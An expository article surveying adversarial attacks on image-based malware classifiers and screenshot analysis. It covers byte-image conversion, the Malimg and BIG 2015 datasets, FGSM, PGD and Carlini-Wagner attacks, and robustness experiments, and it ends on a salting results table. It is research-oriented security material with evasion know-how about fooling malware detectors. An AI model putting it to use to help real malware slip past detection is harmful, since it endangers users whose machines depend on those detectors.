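# Adversarial perturbations against image-based and screenshot-based malware analysis

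## How files and screens become images for a malware detector

Malware is software that damages a computer, steals from it or spies on its owner. Antivirus products have long recognised it by signatures, short byte sequences unique to a known malicious program, so malware authors alter their programs until the signature no longer matches. Analysts can also disassemble a file and study its code, or run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does, which takes minutes per file. Since 2011, some researchers have instead converted suspect files into images and used an image classifier to label them. Other security tools apply vision models to screenshots of suspicious web pages or infected desktops.

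All these systems share a weakness with other vision models. An attacker can make them give a wrong answer by changing the pixels in the right way, often only slightly. How much this helps the attacker depends on where the pixels come from.

### From bytes to pixels

Every file is a sequence of bytes, and every byte is a number from 0 to 255. A greyscale picture is a grid of numbers in the same range, with 0 for black and 255 for white. A converter makes a byte image by reading the file from start to end and filling the grid row by row, one byte per pixel.

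The width of the image is a choice, and the height then follows from the length of the file. The slides for Nataraj's *Malware Images*, the talk that presented the method, set the width by file size: 32 pixels for files under 10 kB, 64 for 10 to 30 kB, and so on up to 1,024 for files over 1,000 kB. Nataraj picked these values by eye, and the project page, UC Santa Barbara's *Signal Processing for Malware Analysis*, describes "some arbitrariness" in the choice of width. The choice matters because the width determines which bytes end up above and below one another.

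Take the twelve bytes with which a typical Windows program begins: 77, 90, 144, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. At width four they make this picture:

```
77   90  144    0
 3    0    0    0
 4    0    0    0
```

If bytes, rows and columns are numbered from zero, byte *i* goes in row ⌊*i*/4⌋ (*i* divided by 4, rounded down) and in the column given by the remainder. Byte 8, which has the value 4, is therefore the first in the third row. Adding one byte to the front of the file would shift every value one place to the right, and the last value in each row would move to the start of the next.

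Files differ in length, and most image models need an input of fixed size, so the converter usually resizes the picture. Nataraj, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2011), in *A Comparative Assessment of Malware Classification*, shrank it to 64×64 pixels; neural networks often take 224×224. Mitu (2026), in *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, describes the usual methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one source pixel into each new pixel, bilinear blends the four nearest, and bicubic blends about sixteen. If the converter halves the width of the tiny picture above by averaging neighbouring pairs, the top row becomes 83.5 and 72, and the 83.5 could have come from bytes 77 and 90 or from 80 and 87. If it copies the left pixel of each pair instead, the row becomes 77 and 144, and the 90 has no influence on the model.

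Some converters cut the file instead of shrinking the image. In *A Comparison of Selected Image Transformation Techniques for Malware Classification*, Agrawal, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) used only the first 50,176 bytes of each file, enough to fill 224×224 pixels, and padded shorter files with zeros. In 15 of their 17 malware families, this truncated more than 95% of the files. The average file in one family, Agensla, is about 1.1 MB, so the image covers less than 5% of it, and changing the rest would not alter any pixels. *Random CapsNet Forest Model for Imbalanced Malware Type Classification Task* (2019) describes another method, which uses rows of 256 bytes whatever the file size and produces a final image of 112×112 pixels.

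Some more elaborate conversions lay the bytes along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps neighbours in the file close together in the picture. Others plot the randomness of each stretch of the file, or count how often one byte value follows another. Agrawal and colleagues compared eight conversions and found that several performed about equally well, which they took to suggest that the strength of image models matters more than the details of the conversion. Those details matter a good deal to an attacker, because the same edit to a file changes different pixels under each conversion.

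### Why related malware looks alike

*Malware Images* (Nataraj, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method on the premise that malware authors mostly modify existing malware. Analysts call a group of programs with common code and function a family, and its members tend to produce pictures with similar layout and texture. In an extreme case from Nataraj's doctoral thesis, *A Signal Processing Approach To Malware Analysis* (2015), two variants of the Regin malware, each 13,284 bytes long, differ in seven bytes. Besides shared code, Mitu attributes the resemblance to embedded resources, padding and the general layout of the file, any of which can give a family a recognisable look without being what makes it malicious.

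An image-based classifier can still recognize malware families after packing if it has trained on examples of each combination of family and packer. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a routine that restores it at run time, which thoroughly changes the bytes on disk. Nataraj packed ten families with eight different packers and trained a classifier that treated each combination as a separate class. It labelled 99.44% of the 900 files correctly, so packing had changed how each family looked without removing the differences between families.

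The original classifier, simple by present standards, passed the image through 20 filters tuned to edges and textures of different sizes and orientations. It then averaged each filter's response within each cell of a 4×4 grid, reducing the file to 320 numbers (4 × 4 × 20). It gave a new file the most common family label among its nearest neighbours in the training set. Nataraj and colleagues reported 98% accuracy on 9,458 files from 25 families.

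Speed was a large part of the appeal of classifying malware by image. Nataraj and colleagues compared this method with analysis of running malware on 393 files from six families. The image method was 95% accurate and took about 50 milliseconds per file, while the behavioural analysis was 98% accurate and took about three minutes. On a collection of 63,002 files in 531 families, the image method agreed with Microsoft's antivirus labels only 72% of the time, which the researchers attributed partly to the labels themselves.

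### Malimg, BIG 2015 and what counts as detection

Malimg, released by the Santa Barbara group, is one of two datasets that dominate the research. Lima and Gondim (2026), in *Malware Classification from Binary Images Using Machine Learning*, count 9,339 samples across its 25 families, slightly fewer samples than in the 2011 abstract. They reviewed 69 studies and found that more than 60% used Malimg, although its samples date from before 2012. The best accuracy on it is 99.97%, which leaves little room for improvement and is weak evidence of performance on newer malware. Only eight of the 69 studies tested on several datasets. In one of those eight, the same network scored 98.21% on one dataset and 79.58% on another.

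Malimg also contains only images, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, so a researcher who alters one has no original program to edit or to run afterwards.

Microsoft released the other dataset, BIG 2015, for a public competition. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018) describes almost half a terabyte of data from more than 20,000 samples. The labelled training set contains 10,868 of them. According to *Malware Classification using Deep Learning based Feature Extraction* (2019), the 10,873 test samples had no public labels, so researchers use only the training set. The training set's nine classes range from 2,942 files of Kelihos version 3 to 42 of Simda, so a classifier that never predicted Simda would lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy. One class, Obfuscator.ACY, is hardly a family, since it includes any kind of obfuscated malware.

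BIG 2015 supplies bytes as hexadecimal text, but Microsoft removed each file's header so that nobody could run it. Many files also contain question marks in place of byte values. *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) deletes these marks, drops the files that contain nothing else, and reports a dataset size of 10,860 samples.

Neither dataset includes harmless software, so both test whether a model can name the family of a file already known to be malicious. Brosolo, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Security Through the Eyes of AI*, call this malware classification and separate it from malware detection, which means finding out whether malware is present. Nataraj considers detection the harder problem. Both missed malware and false alarms can do harm, and a detector that wrongly flags an essential system file can stop the computer working.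 Researchers who want to test detection on BIG 2015 have to add benign files from elsewhere, as *HilEnT* (2026) did. A model may then learn to tell the two collections apart by accidental differences in how people assembled them.

An attack on a family classifier can succeed without helping the file evade detection. If a perturbation makes the classifier mistake Ramnit for Vundo, the attack counts as a success in the experiment, but the file is still classified as malware. To get the file past a detector, the perturbation would have to change the label from "malicious" to "benign".

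### Three kinds of model

Most byte-image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds the results, so the output is high wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to those outputs, combining evidence from larger areas, and the last layer produces a score for each class. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled examples, so researchers do not have to design features by hand. In the review by Lima and Gondim, 42 of the 69 studies used a version of ResNet, a convolutional network. Many classifiers start from weights that other researchers trained on ordinary photographs.

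A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then applies self-attention, which recalculates each patch's numbers as a weighted mixture of the numbers for all patches, with weights that depend on the content. This lets it relate a patch near the top of a byte image to one near the bottom in a single step, where a convolutional network would need several layers. Vision transformers need more training data than convolutional networks. Lima and Gondim found them in only seven studies and cite a comparison on Malimg in which a convolutional network scored 99.44% and beat three transformer designs. On a collection of 1.26 million images, a transformer named SHERLOCK separated malicious from benign files with 97% accuracy. It did far worse at naming the 696 families, with an F1 score of 0.491 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed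 cases and false alarms).

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. One common design uses an image encoder, often a vision transformer, to turn the picture into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside the words of a question. The model then generates its answer piece by piece instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so an analyst can ask which program a user was installing or which web address is visible. The answer may omit the address, invent one or misread a single letter, and an experimenter has to decide which of these errors counts as a successful attack.

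### What a screenshot is for

Convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models can all process screenshots. A screenshot shows what a program or web page displayed and contains no bytes of the malicious file.

One use of screenshots is to detect phishing pages, which imitate genuine login pages to collect passwords. Lists of known bad addresses lag behind because the average phishing page lasts only a few hours, according to *A Review of Computer Vision Methods in Network Security* (Zhao, Masood and Seneviratne, 2020). The imitation is harder for an attacker to give up than the address, so visual phishing detectors compare a screenshot, or a logo within it, with genuine pages and treat a close match at the wrong address as a warning.

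The other use of screenshots is to investigate infections that have already happened. Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and some also take a picture of the victim's screen at or soon after infection. This screenshot is packaged with the stolen data in a stealer log. According to *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026), more than 110 million stealer logs have circulated on underground platforms in five years, far too many for people to read. The screenshots can show the lure, such as an offer of cracked software or a cheating tool for a game, and a 2025 study by Ruellan and colleagues used the vision-language model gpt-4o-mini to extract from them how the infection happened. Because the computer is already infected by this point, the effect of misleading the model would be to give analysts a wrong account of the infection.

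### Measuring an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. *ATMPA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an early attack on byte-image classifiers, uses the standard notation *x*\* = *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the original picture, *δ* is the perturbation and *x*\* is the picture the model receives. An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

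The perturbation budget, *ε*, limits the size of the change. Most experiments apply it to each pixel separately, so that |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjacent grey levels then differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 0.02 allows a change of up to five levels, so the first pixel of the example above could move from 77 to any value between 72 and 82. The attacker can change every pixel within this limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) searches for a harmful perturbation in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps.

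In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model. Some black-box attackers can still submit images and observe the model's answers, while others must develop the perturbation on their own model and hope it also works on the target. A white-box result shows how fragile a model is under the worst conditions, but an outsider attacking a real product may be able to do much less.

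The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, and it depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 files correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 54 of those while the other ten remain wrong. The success rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%. Counting all 100 files would give 64%, because it would include the ten files that the model mislabeled without the attack.

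Small perturbation budgets come from research on photographs, where the aim was to fool the model without a person noticing. That aim makes sense for screenshots, because a visitor may distrust a phishing page with a smeared logo, and an analyst may open an infection screenshot to check what the model reported. Liu and colleagues apply the same standard to byte images and want perturbations small enough "to escape the observation from other users". In routine scanning, though, no one sees the byte image as it passes from converter to classifier. A few analysts do study byte images, and *Through the Static* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) proposes heat maps to help them.

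The attacker's changes there must keep the program working. In the twelve-byte example, the opening values 77 and 90 are the codes for the letters "MZ", by which Windows recognises an executable file. Raising 77 to 78 changes the picture by one step of grey, which is invisible and well within the budget of 0.02, but the file will no longer start. A change that filled half the picture with noise but kept the program running would be far more useful to the attacker.

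## How gradient attacks choose the pixels to change

A 224×224 byte image has 50,176 pixels, and a budget of two grey levels allows up to five values for each, so there are too many combinations to try them all. A white-box attacker can instead use the same gradient calculation that trains a neural network to find whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

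Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For most classifiers, this is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a detector gives a malicious file a 0.9 probability of being malicious, the loss is about 0.11. If that probability falls to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. During training, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient with respect to the weights, and the training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

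The attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the pixels, which gives one number per pixel. If a pixel's number is 0.8, brightening the pixel by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.008. If the number is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. These estimates become less reliable further from the original picture because the numbers change as the pixels change.

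Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method on this calculation:

*x*\* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* and *x*\* are again the original and the attacked picture, *y* is the correct label, *θ* the model's weights and *J* the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative number with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged.

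The top row of the twelve-byte picture is 77, 90, 144 and 0. Suppose the gradient for those pixels is 0.8, −0.02, 0.3 and −0.5. With a budget of two grey levels, FGSM changes the row to 79, 88, 146 and 0. FGSM would darken the last pixel, but it is already black, so it stays at 0. Seven of the picture's twelve bytes are zeros, so the attacker can only brighten them.

The second pixel changes as much as the first, although its gradient is forty times smaller, because a per-pixel budget limits each pixel separately. Changing one pixel less does not let the attacker change another one more.

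### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds the results to get a score. A perturbation *δ* changes the score by the sum of all the products *wᵢδᵢ*. If the attacker gives every *δᵢ* the size *ε* and the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive and the score rises by

*ε* · *m* · *n*

where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 50,176 pixels, an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of 0.01, the score rises by about 0.50, although the average pixel contributes only 0.00001.

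Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the average effect on the score is zero, and the standard deviation is *ε* · *m* · √*n*, or about 0.002, if the weights are all of similar size. The aligned change is therefore 224 times (√50,176) larger than a typical random one, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. This is why a classifier can be accurate on images with random noise and still misclassify them under an equally faint attack.

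Whether a shift of 0.50 is enough depends on the file's original score. Suppose a detector calls a file malicious when its score *s* is above zero, and converts *s* to a probability with the logistic formula, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Lowering a score of 0.3 by 0.50 reduces the probability from 0.57 to 0.45, so the file passes as benign. A file with a score of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, would need about four times the budget.

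The possible shift also depends on the number of pixels. With the same average weight, it would be only 0.04 for a 64×64 picture. But a model trained on smaller pictures would probably have larger weights, so shrinking the input is not a reliable protection.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of deep networks, whereas some earlier explanations had blamed their non-linearity. They argued that engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, and that this makes the networks vulnerable. They tested FGSM on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, the attack raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. When they trained such a network on images with random noise of the same size, it still misclassified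 86.2%, presumably because random noise so rarely aligns with the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) found more direct evidence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 ordinary images to an adversarial version and recorded the network's raw score for the wrong class along the way. The score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, on both datasets they tried. This supports the linear account, at least along the paths an attacker would take.

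### Taking many steps

FGSM relies on a gradient calculated at the original picture, which may no longer be accurate by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent recalculates it after every small move:

*xᵗ*⁺¹ = Π(*xᵗ* + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *xᵗ*, *y*)))

In this formula, *xᵗ* is the image after *t* steps and *α* is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* back to that limit and keeps every pixel between black and white. The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss, so it is descent only on the negative of the loss.

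*Q-MALDetect* (El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues, 2026) ran PGD for 50 steps of 0.001 and limited each pixel's total change to 0.01. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches that limit after ten steps. In the remaining 40, the attack can still reverse the direction of change for other pixels as the picture around them changes. On the paper's undefended detector for Linux programs, PGD succeeded on 52.3% of the malware and FGSM on 42.3%.

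Gradient ascent can stop at a minor peak in the loss and miss a higher one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. PGD is a much harder test than FGSM, and if they are right, it is also a good test of how a model copes with gradient attacks in general.

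### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD start with a budget and look for the largest error within it. The attack that Carlini and Wagner designed starts with the wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces it. The most common version minimises

‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)

The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The second is a penalty for failing to fool the model, and *c* sets how heavily it counts. For an attack aimed at class *t*, the penalty for a picture *x*′ is

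*f*(*x*′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ, −*κ*)

where *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ is the logit for class *i*, meaning the model's raw score before it converts the scores to probabilities. If a file has a logit of 3.2 for malicious and 1.1 for benign, and the attacker wants it to look benign, the penalty is 2.1. With *κ* at zero, the penalty disappears as soon as benign draws level. With *κ* at 1, the search continues to gain until benign is ahead by 1, which takes a larger change and makes the model more confident in its mistake.

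If *c* is too small, the search minimizes its objective by leaving the picture almost unchanged, and the attack fails. If *c* is too large, the search gives too little weight to keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of *c* for each attack, with 10,000 steps for each value, whereas FGSM needs a single step. To keep the pixels between 0 and 1, they wrote the attacked picture as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and searched over *w*. Because tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, *w* can be any number.

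The penalty uses logits because cross-entropy loss, which most earlier attackers had used, performed worst of the seven penalties Carlini and Wagner compared. The best penalty needed changes about a third as large. The slope of the cross-entropy loss averaged about one millionth around an ordinary image and one half at the nearest adversarial one, so a value of *c* large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

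They also built versions for two other measures of perturbation size. One limits the largest change to any pixel, as FGSM and PGD do, and the other limits the number of pixels changed. The second is appealing for malware because an attacker may be able to edit only some of a program's bytes.

### Grey levels and whole bytes

These formulas work with fractions, but a byte is a whole number. A budget of 0.01 equals 2.55 grey levels, so FGSM would raise the first byte of the example from 77 to 79.55, which a byte cannot store. Rounding to 80 makes the change 0.0118, which exceeds the budget, while rounding to 79 makes it 0.0078 and leaves part of the budget unused. An experimenter can avoid the problem by setting the budget in whole levels, such as 2/255.

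Rounding pixel values to whole numbers hardly affects FGSM but can make other attacks fail. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 attack and verification tools on ordinary image classifiers and checked whether the resulting images still fooled the model after rounding. FGSM's success rate fell from 98.61% to 98.58% with a budget of 0.3, and did not fall with a budget of 76/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. That attack looks for changes only just large enough to fool the model, so rounding can undo them.

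Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to do only slight damage. When it made an attack fail, they changed the image one pixel at a time, by whole levels, and they report that this always restored the attack. Bu and colleagues ran the published program with its default settings, so their 10% reflects careless use of the attack more than its limits. Carlini and Wagner also fooled Inception v3, a convolutional network for photographs, by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of at most one grey level.

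### An early attack that needed large changes

Liu and colleagues describe their 2018 attack, ATMPA, as the first of this kind on image-based malware detectors. They took the malware in BIG 2015, added 1,000 benign Windows programs and tried to make the malware pass as benign. Microsoft had stripped the headers from the malware, so unless Liu and colleagues did the same to the benign programs, a detector could have told the two groups apart just by checking for headers.

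The perturbations were calculated on Inception v3 and tested on three types of detector: a convolutional network of the same design; a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes; and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each type was also tested with a wavelet transform before it to separate the image's coarse pattern from its fine detail.

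FGSM succeeded almost every time at the budgets in this table. The last two columns convert those budgets to grey levels for two possible pixel scales, because Liu and colleagues do not state which scale they used.

| Detector | *ε* | Success rate | Grey levels, scale 0 to 1 | Grey levels, scale −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.4 | 100% | 102 | 51 |
| The same, with wavelets | 0.5 | 100% | 128 | 64 |
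| Support vector machine | 0.5 | 100% | 128 | 64 |
| The same, with wavelets | 0.6 | 99.8% | 153 | 77 |
| Random forest | 0.4 | 100% | 102 | 51 |
| The same, with wavelets | 0.6 | 99.7% | 153 | 77 |

The scale matters because software packages prepare pixels differently. According to Bu and colleagues, one common version of Inception v3 takes values from −1 to 1, so a given *ε* represents half as many grey levels as it would on a scale from 0 to 1.

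Liu and colleagues call their perturbations "tiny" and "subtle", which is hard to accept on either scale. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives the usual FGSM budgets as 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 8/255 for the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Even on the more generous reading, the smallest budget in the table is more than six times the CIFAR-10 budget. On the scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, since no pixel is further than 0.5 from the middle. No detector could then tell malware from harmless software, so failure at that budget is weak evidence that a detector is especially vulnerable.

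Their Carlini-Wagner results also reached 99.7% to 100%, but the distortions are difficult to interpret. For the plain convolutional network, they list 0.23 for the version that limits the number of changed pixels. A pixel count must be a whole number, so this may be a share of the pixels. They list 0.30 for the version that limits the overall change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) and 0.36 for the version that limits the largest change to any pixel. If these two figures use the same scale, an overall change of 0.30 means that no pixel changed by more than 0.30. Either the scales differ or the version that limits the largest change found a worse solution than the version that limits the overall change.

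ATMPA showed that gradient attacks could defeat this kind of detector. Liu and colleagues made the perturbations on a neural network, then reused the same images against a support vector machine and a random forest, where the attack succeeded less often. It remained unclear how small a change could fool a byte-image classifier.

### Failure at a few grey levels

Recent experiments have used much smaller budgets. *ThreatVisionAI* (Taylor and BusiReddyGari, July 2026) attacked a classifier for the 25 Malimg families that combines three networks. A convolutional network with 50% of the vote reads the 224×224 byte image directly. A second convolutional network, with 40%, reads a wavelet version, in which each block of four pixels becomes one number for its overall brightness and three for the differences within it. A small vision transformer with the remaining 10% reads the same wavelet version.

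They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and used FGSM on the 957 test images:

| *ε* | Grey levels | Accuracy | Images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.01% | 938 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 59.46% | 569 |
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 11.18% | 107 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 7.84% | 75 |

The accuracy figures count all the test images, including 19 that the model misclassified without any attack. Under attack, it misclassified at least 39% of the other 938 at the smallest budget, 89% at the middle one and 92% at the largest.

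At a budget of 0.05, the model is right about a quarter as often as a program that always answers "Allaple.A", the family that makes up 31% of the dataset. This suggests that the attack makes the model favour wrong families. If the perturbation only hid the useful patterns, we would expect accuracy to fall to somewhere near the level of guessing.

The wavelet branch offered little protection against an attacker with this much knowledge. A wavelet transform consists of sums and differences of pixels, so the attacker can still calculate a gradient through it. The transformer's own robustness is unclear, because Taylor and BusiReddyGari attacked only the combined model, in which the transformer has just a tenth of the vote. They also used only FGSM, and PGD with the same budgets would probably have lowered the accuracy further.

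Other work from 2026 supports this. El Maouaki and colleagues used FGSM at a budget of 0.01 to get their 42.3%, which is close to the loss that Taylor and BusiReddyGari found on a very different model. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that 20 steps of PGD with a budget of only 2/255 bypassed an undefended detector every time, in every month of test data.

### Who can edit the picture

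In all these experiments, the attacker changes the image after the converter has made it. Taylor and BusiReddyGari had no programs to rebuild because they used Malimg, and El Maouaki and colleagues do not claim that the images from their FGSM and PGD attacks correspond to valid files. The results measure how sensitive a classifier is to an attacker's edits to its input image.

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can interfere while the system converts the file to an image. An attacker with that access would have little need for gradients, because they could substitute the image of a harmless program. An ordinary malware author can supply only the file. To reproduce an FGSM image exactly, the author would have to change almost every byte that the classifier reads, including the program's instructions.

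## What byte-image classifiers rely on

A malware author who cannot set individual pixels can still change broad features of a file, such as the order of its parts or whether its contents are compressed. Whether this misleads a classifier depends on which image features it uses. Researchers have studied which features matter without using gradients, by flipping, brightening, cropping or overwriting byte images and measuring the change in accuracy.

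### Flips, rotations and brightness

*Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations* (Tănăsescu, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, is the most systematic of these tests. Tănăsescu trained ResNet18, a small version of ResNet, on images of synthetic malware with its harmful functions disabled. The dataset contains 20,020 images, half in greyscale and half in colour, in 14 classes: twelve malware families, harmless Windows programs and harmless Linux programs. Accuracy on unaltered test images was at least 99.95%.

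A top-bottom flip reverses the order of the rows. It would turn the twelve-byte picture from earlier into this:

```
 4    0    0    0
 3    0    0    0
77   90  144    0
```

A left-right flip reverses the bytes within each row instead, so the original top row would become 0, 144, 90, 77. The table gives accuracy on greyscale images for a model trained only on unaltered images and for one whose training set included 25% distorted images. The ranges cover rotations in both directions.

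| Change to the test images | Trained on unaltered images | Trained with 25% distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | 96% | 99% |
| Top-bottom flip | 41% | 97% |
| Both flips | 37% | 98% |
| Rotation by 4° | 86–88% | 83–87% |
| Rotation by 10° | 48–49% | 69–73% |
| Rotation by 90° | 22–24% | 40–41% |

A top-bottom flip keeps every row intact, so the first model must depend heavily on the image's vertical arrangement. Tănăsescu concludes that it had learned where certain patterns usually appear in a file. That is plausible, but the flip also mirrors small patterns, so a dark band above a bright one ends up below it. Moving whole blocks up or down without mirroring them would show how much of the effect is due to position alone. Rotation is even harder to interpret because it changes both position and texture, tilting the horizontal streaks typical of byte images.

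Changes in brightness and contrast hardly affected accuracy up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that the model relied more on differences between nearby pixels than on absolute pixel values.

Adding distorted images to the training set restored most of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The distortions were generic, whereas adversarial training uses perturbations aimed at a particular model. Training on top-bottom flips alone raised accuracy on those flips to 99.9%, and to 98% on both flips together. Training on left-right flips helped only with left-right flips. The flipped images evidently still held enough information to identify the class, but the first model had not learned to use it. At the strongest contrast reduction tested, accuracy on greyscale images was still slightly below 60%, even with the distorted training images.

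Rotation doesn't correspond to anything in a real file, and Tănăsescu included it only to learn about the model. The other changes roughly approximate things a malware author could do. A top-bottom flip resembles reordering a program's sections, the blocks that hold its code and data, although the header would have to stay at the start for the program to work. A left-right flip corresponds to storing each row of bytes backwards and adding code that restores their order when the program runs.

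The thesis compares brightness changes to encoding a program by multiplying its bytes by a constant, but this comparison fails if the bytes have to be recovered. Halving the brightness turns both 76 and 77 into 38, and no routine could recover the original value from 38 alone. Strong brightening also loses information because it turns many different values into 255.

Altering the images did less harm in a test on real malware. Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, trained a ResNet18 on Malimg to place images of the same malware family close together. For 94% of unaltered test files, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right family. Random rotations of up to 10° lowered this figure the most, but it stayed above 84%. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels lowered it less. The training had included rotations of the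 same size, which probably explains much of the difference from the Delft result.

### Which part of the file matters

Roy and Di Troia (2025), in *Discriminative Regions and Adversarial Sensitivity in CNN-Based Malware Image Classification*, concluded that the most useful part of a byte image is its bottom-left corner. They added 1,661 images from the malware archive VirusShare to the Malimg dataset, for 11,000 images in 452 families. They then trained and tested networks on square crops, starting at that corner and moving diagonally up and to the right. With 224-pixel squares, the accuracy of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, fell from 87% at the corner to 71%, 43% and finally 36%. They suggest that malware often carries its payload, the harmful code, near the end of the file, which appears at the bottom of the image.

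The experiment only weakly supports that explanation. It shows what a network can learn from a crop, but a network given the whole image might use other features. As Tănăsescu points out, a good result in one corner does not rule out useful features elsewhere. All the squares lay on one diagonal, so Roy and Di Troia never tested the top-left corner, which contains the header, or the bottom-right. They also did not check where the payloads were.

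The furthest crops may also have been mostly empty, because byte images vary in size and many are only a few hundred pixels wide. For squares starting 800 pixels from both edges, the simplest network scored 27.5%, close to the 26.8% it would score by always answering "Allaple.A", the largest family.

The coordinates are also in doubt. Roy and Di Troia place the origin at the bottom left, but most image software counts rows from the top. If their software did too, the most informative squares came from the start of each file.

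The start of a file can help identify its malware family. Deshagouni and colleagues trained a second network on Malimg and another large collection, then tested it on 17 unfamiliar families using only the first 50,176 bytes of each file. The nearest neighbour was from the right family 73.1% of the time, compared with 5.9% for random guessing.

A more direct approach is to train a model on whole images, then cover one region at a time and record how the prediction changes. *The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) uses this approach and two other methods to produce heat maps for a convolutional network. The network was trained to distinguish 15 malware families using 15,605 files collected between 2015 and 2022. For several families, the maps highlighted both the top and the bottom of the image. For AntiFW, all three methods highlighted the header. For Debris, they highlighted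 the area just after it, where files of that family have a distinctive empty stretch. For Lamer, the maps showed no consistent pattern, although the network classified the family reasonably well.

These differences make a single "important region" unlikely. Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, found further signs that the evidence classifiers use is spread across the image. They added training copies in which a black square hid the region that a heat map marked as most important, then tested on complete images. With squares covering 30% of the image, accuracy on malware fell by about three percentage points, while the same treatment lowered accuracy on photographs by up to 17 points. Malware families may leave traces in many places, or the heat maps may often have highlighted padding and other regions of little use.

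### Replacing a few pixels

Roy and Di Troia also tested "salting". They paired images from two classes and copied a random 0.01% to 1% of the pixels from one (about 5 to 500 in a 224×224 image) into the same positions in the other. Salting changes far fewer pixels than FGSM, but it can change a pixel from black to white.

They did not salt images in the test with all 452 families, only in tests with two classes. One was to tell the families VB.AT and Wintrim.BX apart, and the other was to separate Allaple.A from harmless files. They ran both on Malimg alone and on the enlarged dataset:

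| Task and malware data | Before salting | After salting |
|---|---|---|
| Two families, Malimg | GoogLeNet and AlexNet 100%; basic network, LeNet and DenseNet about 80% | LeNet and DenseNet about 50%; basic network improved |
| Two families, enlarged dataset | LeNet and DenseNet about 73%; the other four 100% | LeNet and DenseNet 50%; the other four still 100% |
| Malware or harmless, Malimg | Harmless files only: three networks near 100%, GoogLeNet below 70%, AlexNet below 30% | Basic network and LeNet fell steadily from 100%; DenseNet 50% from the lowest rate; GoogLeNet and AlexNet fell towards 50% |
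| Malware or harmless, enlarged dataset | Harmless files only: all 100% | AlexNet 0% at every rate; the others fell from about 100% towards 0% |

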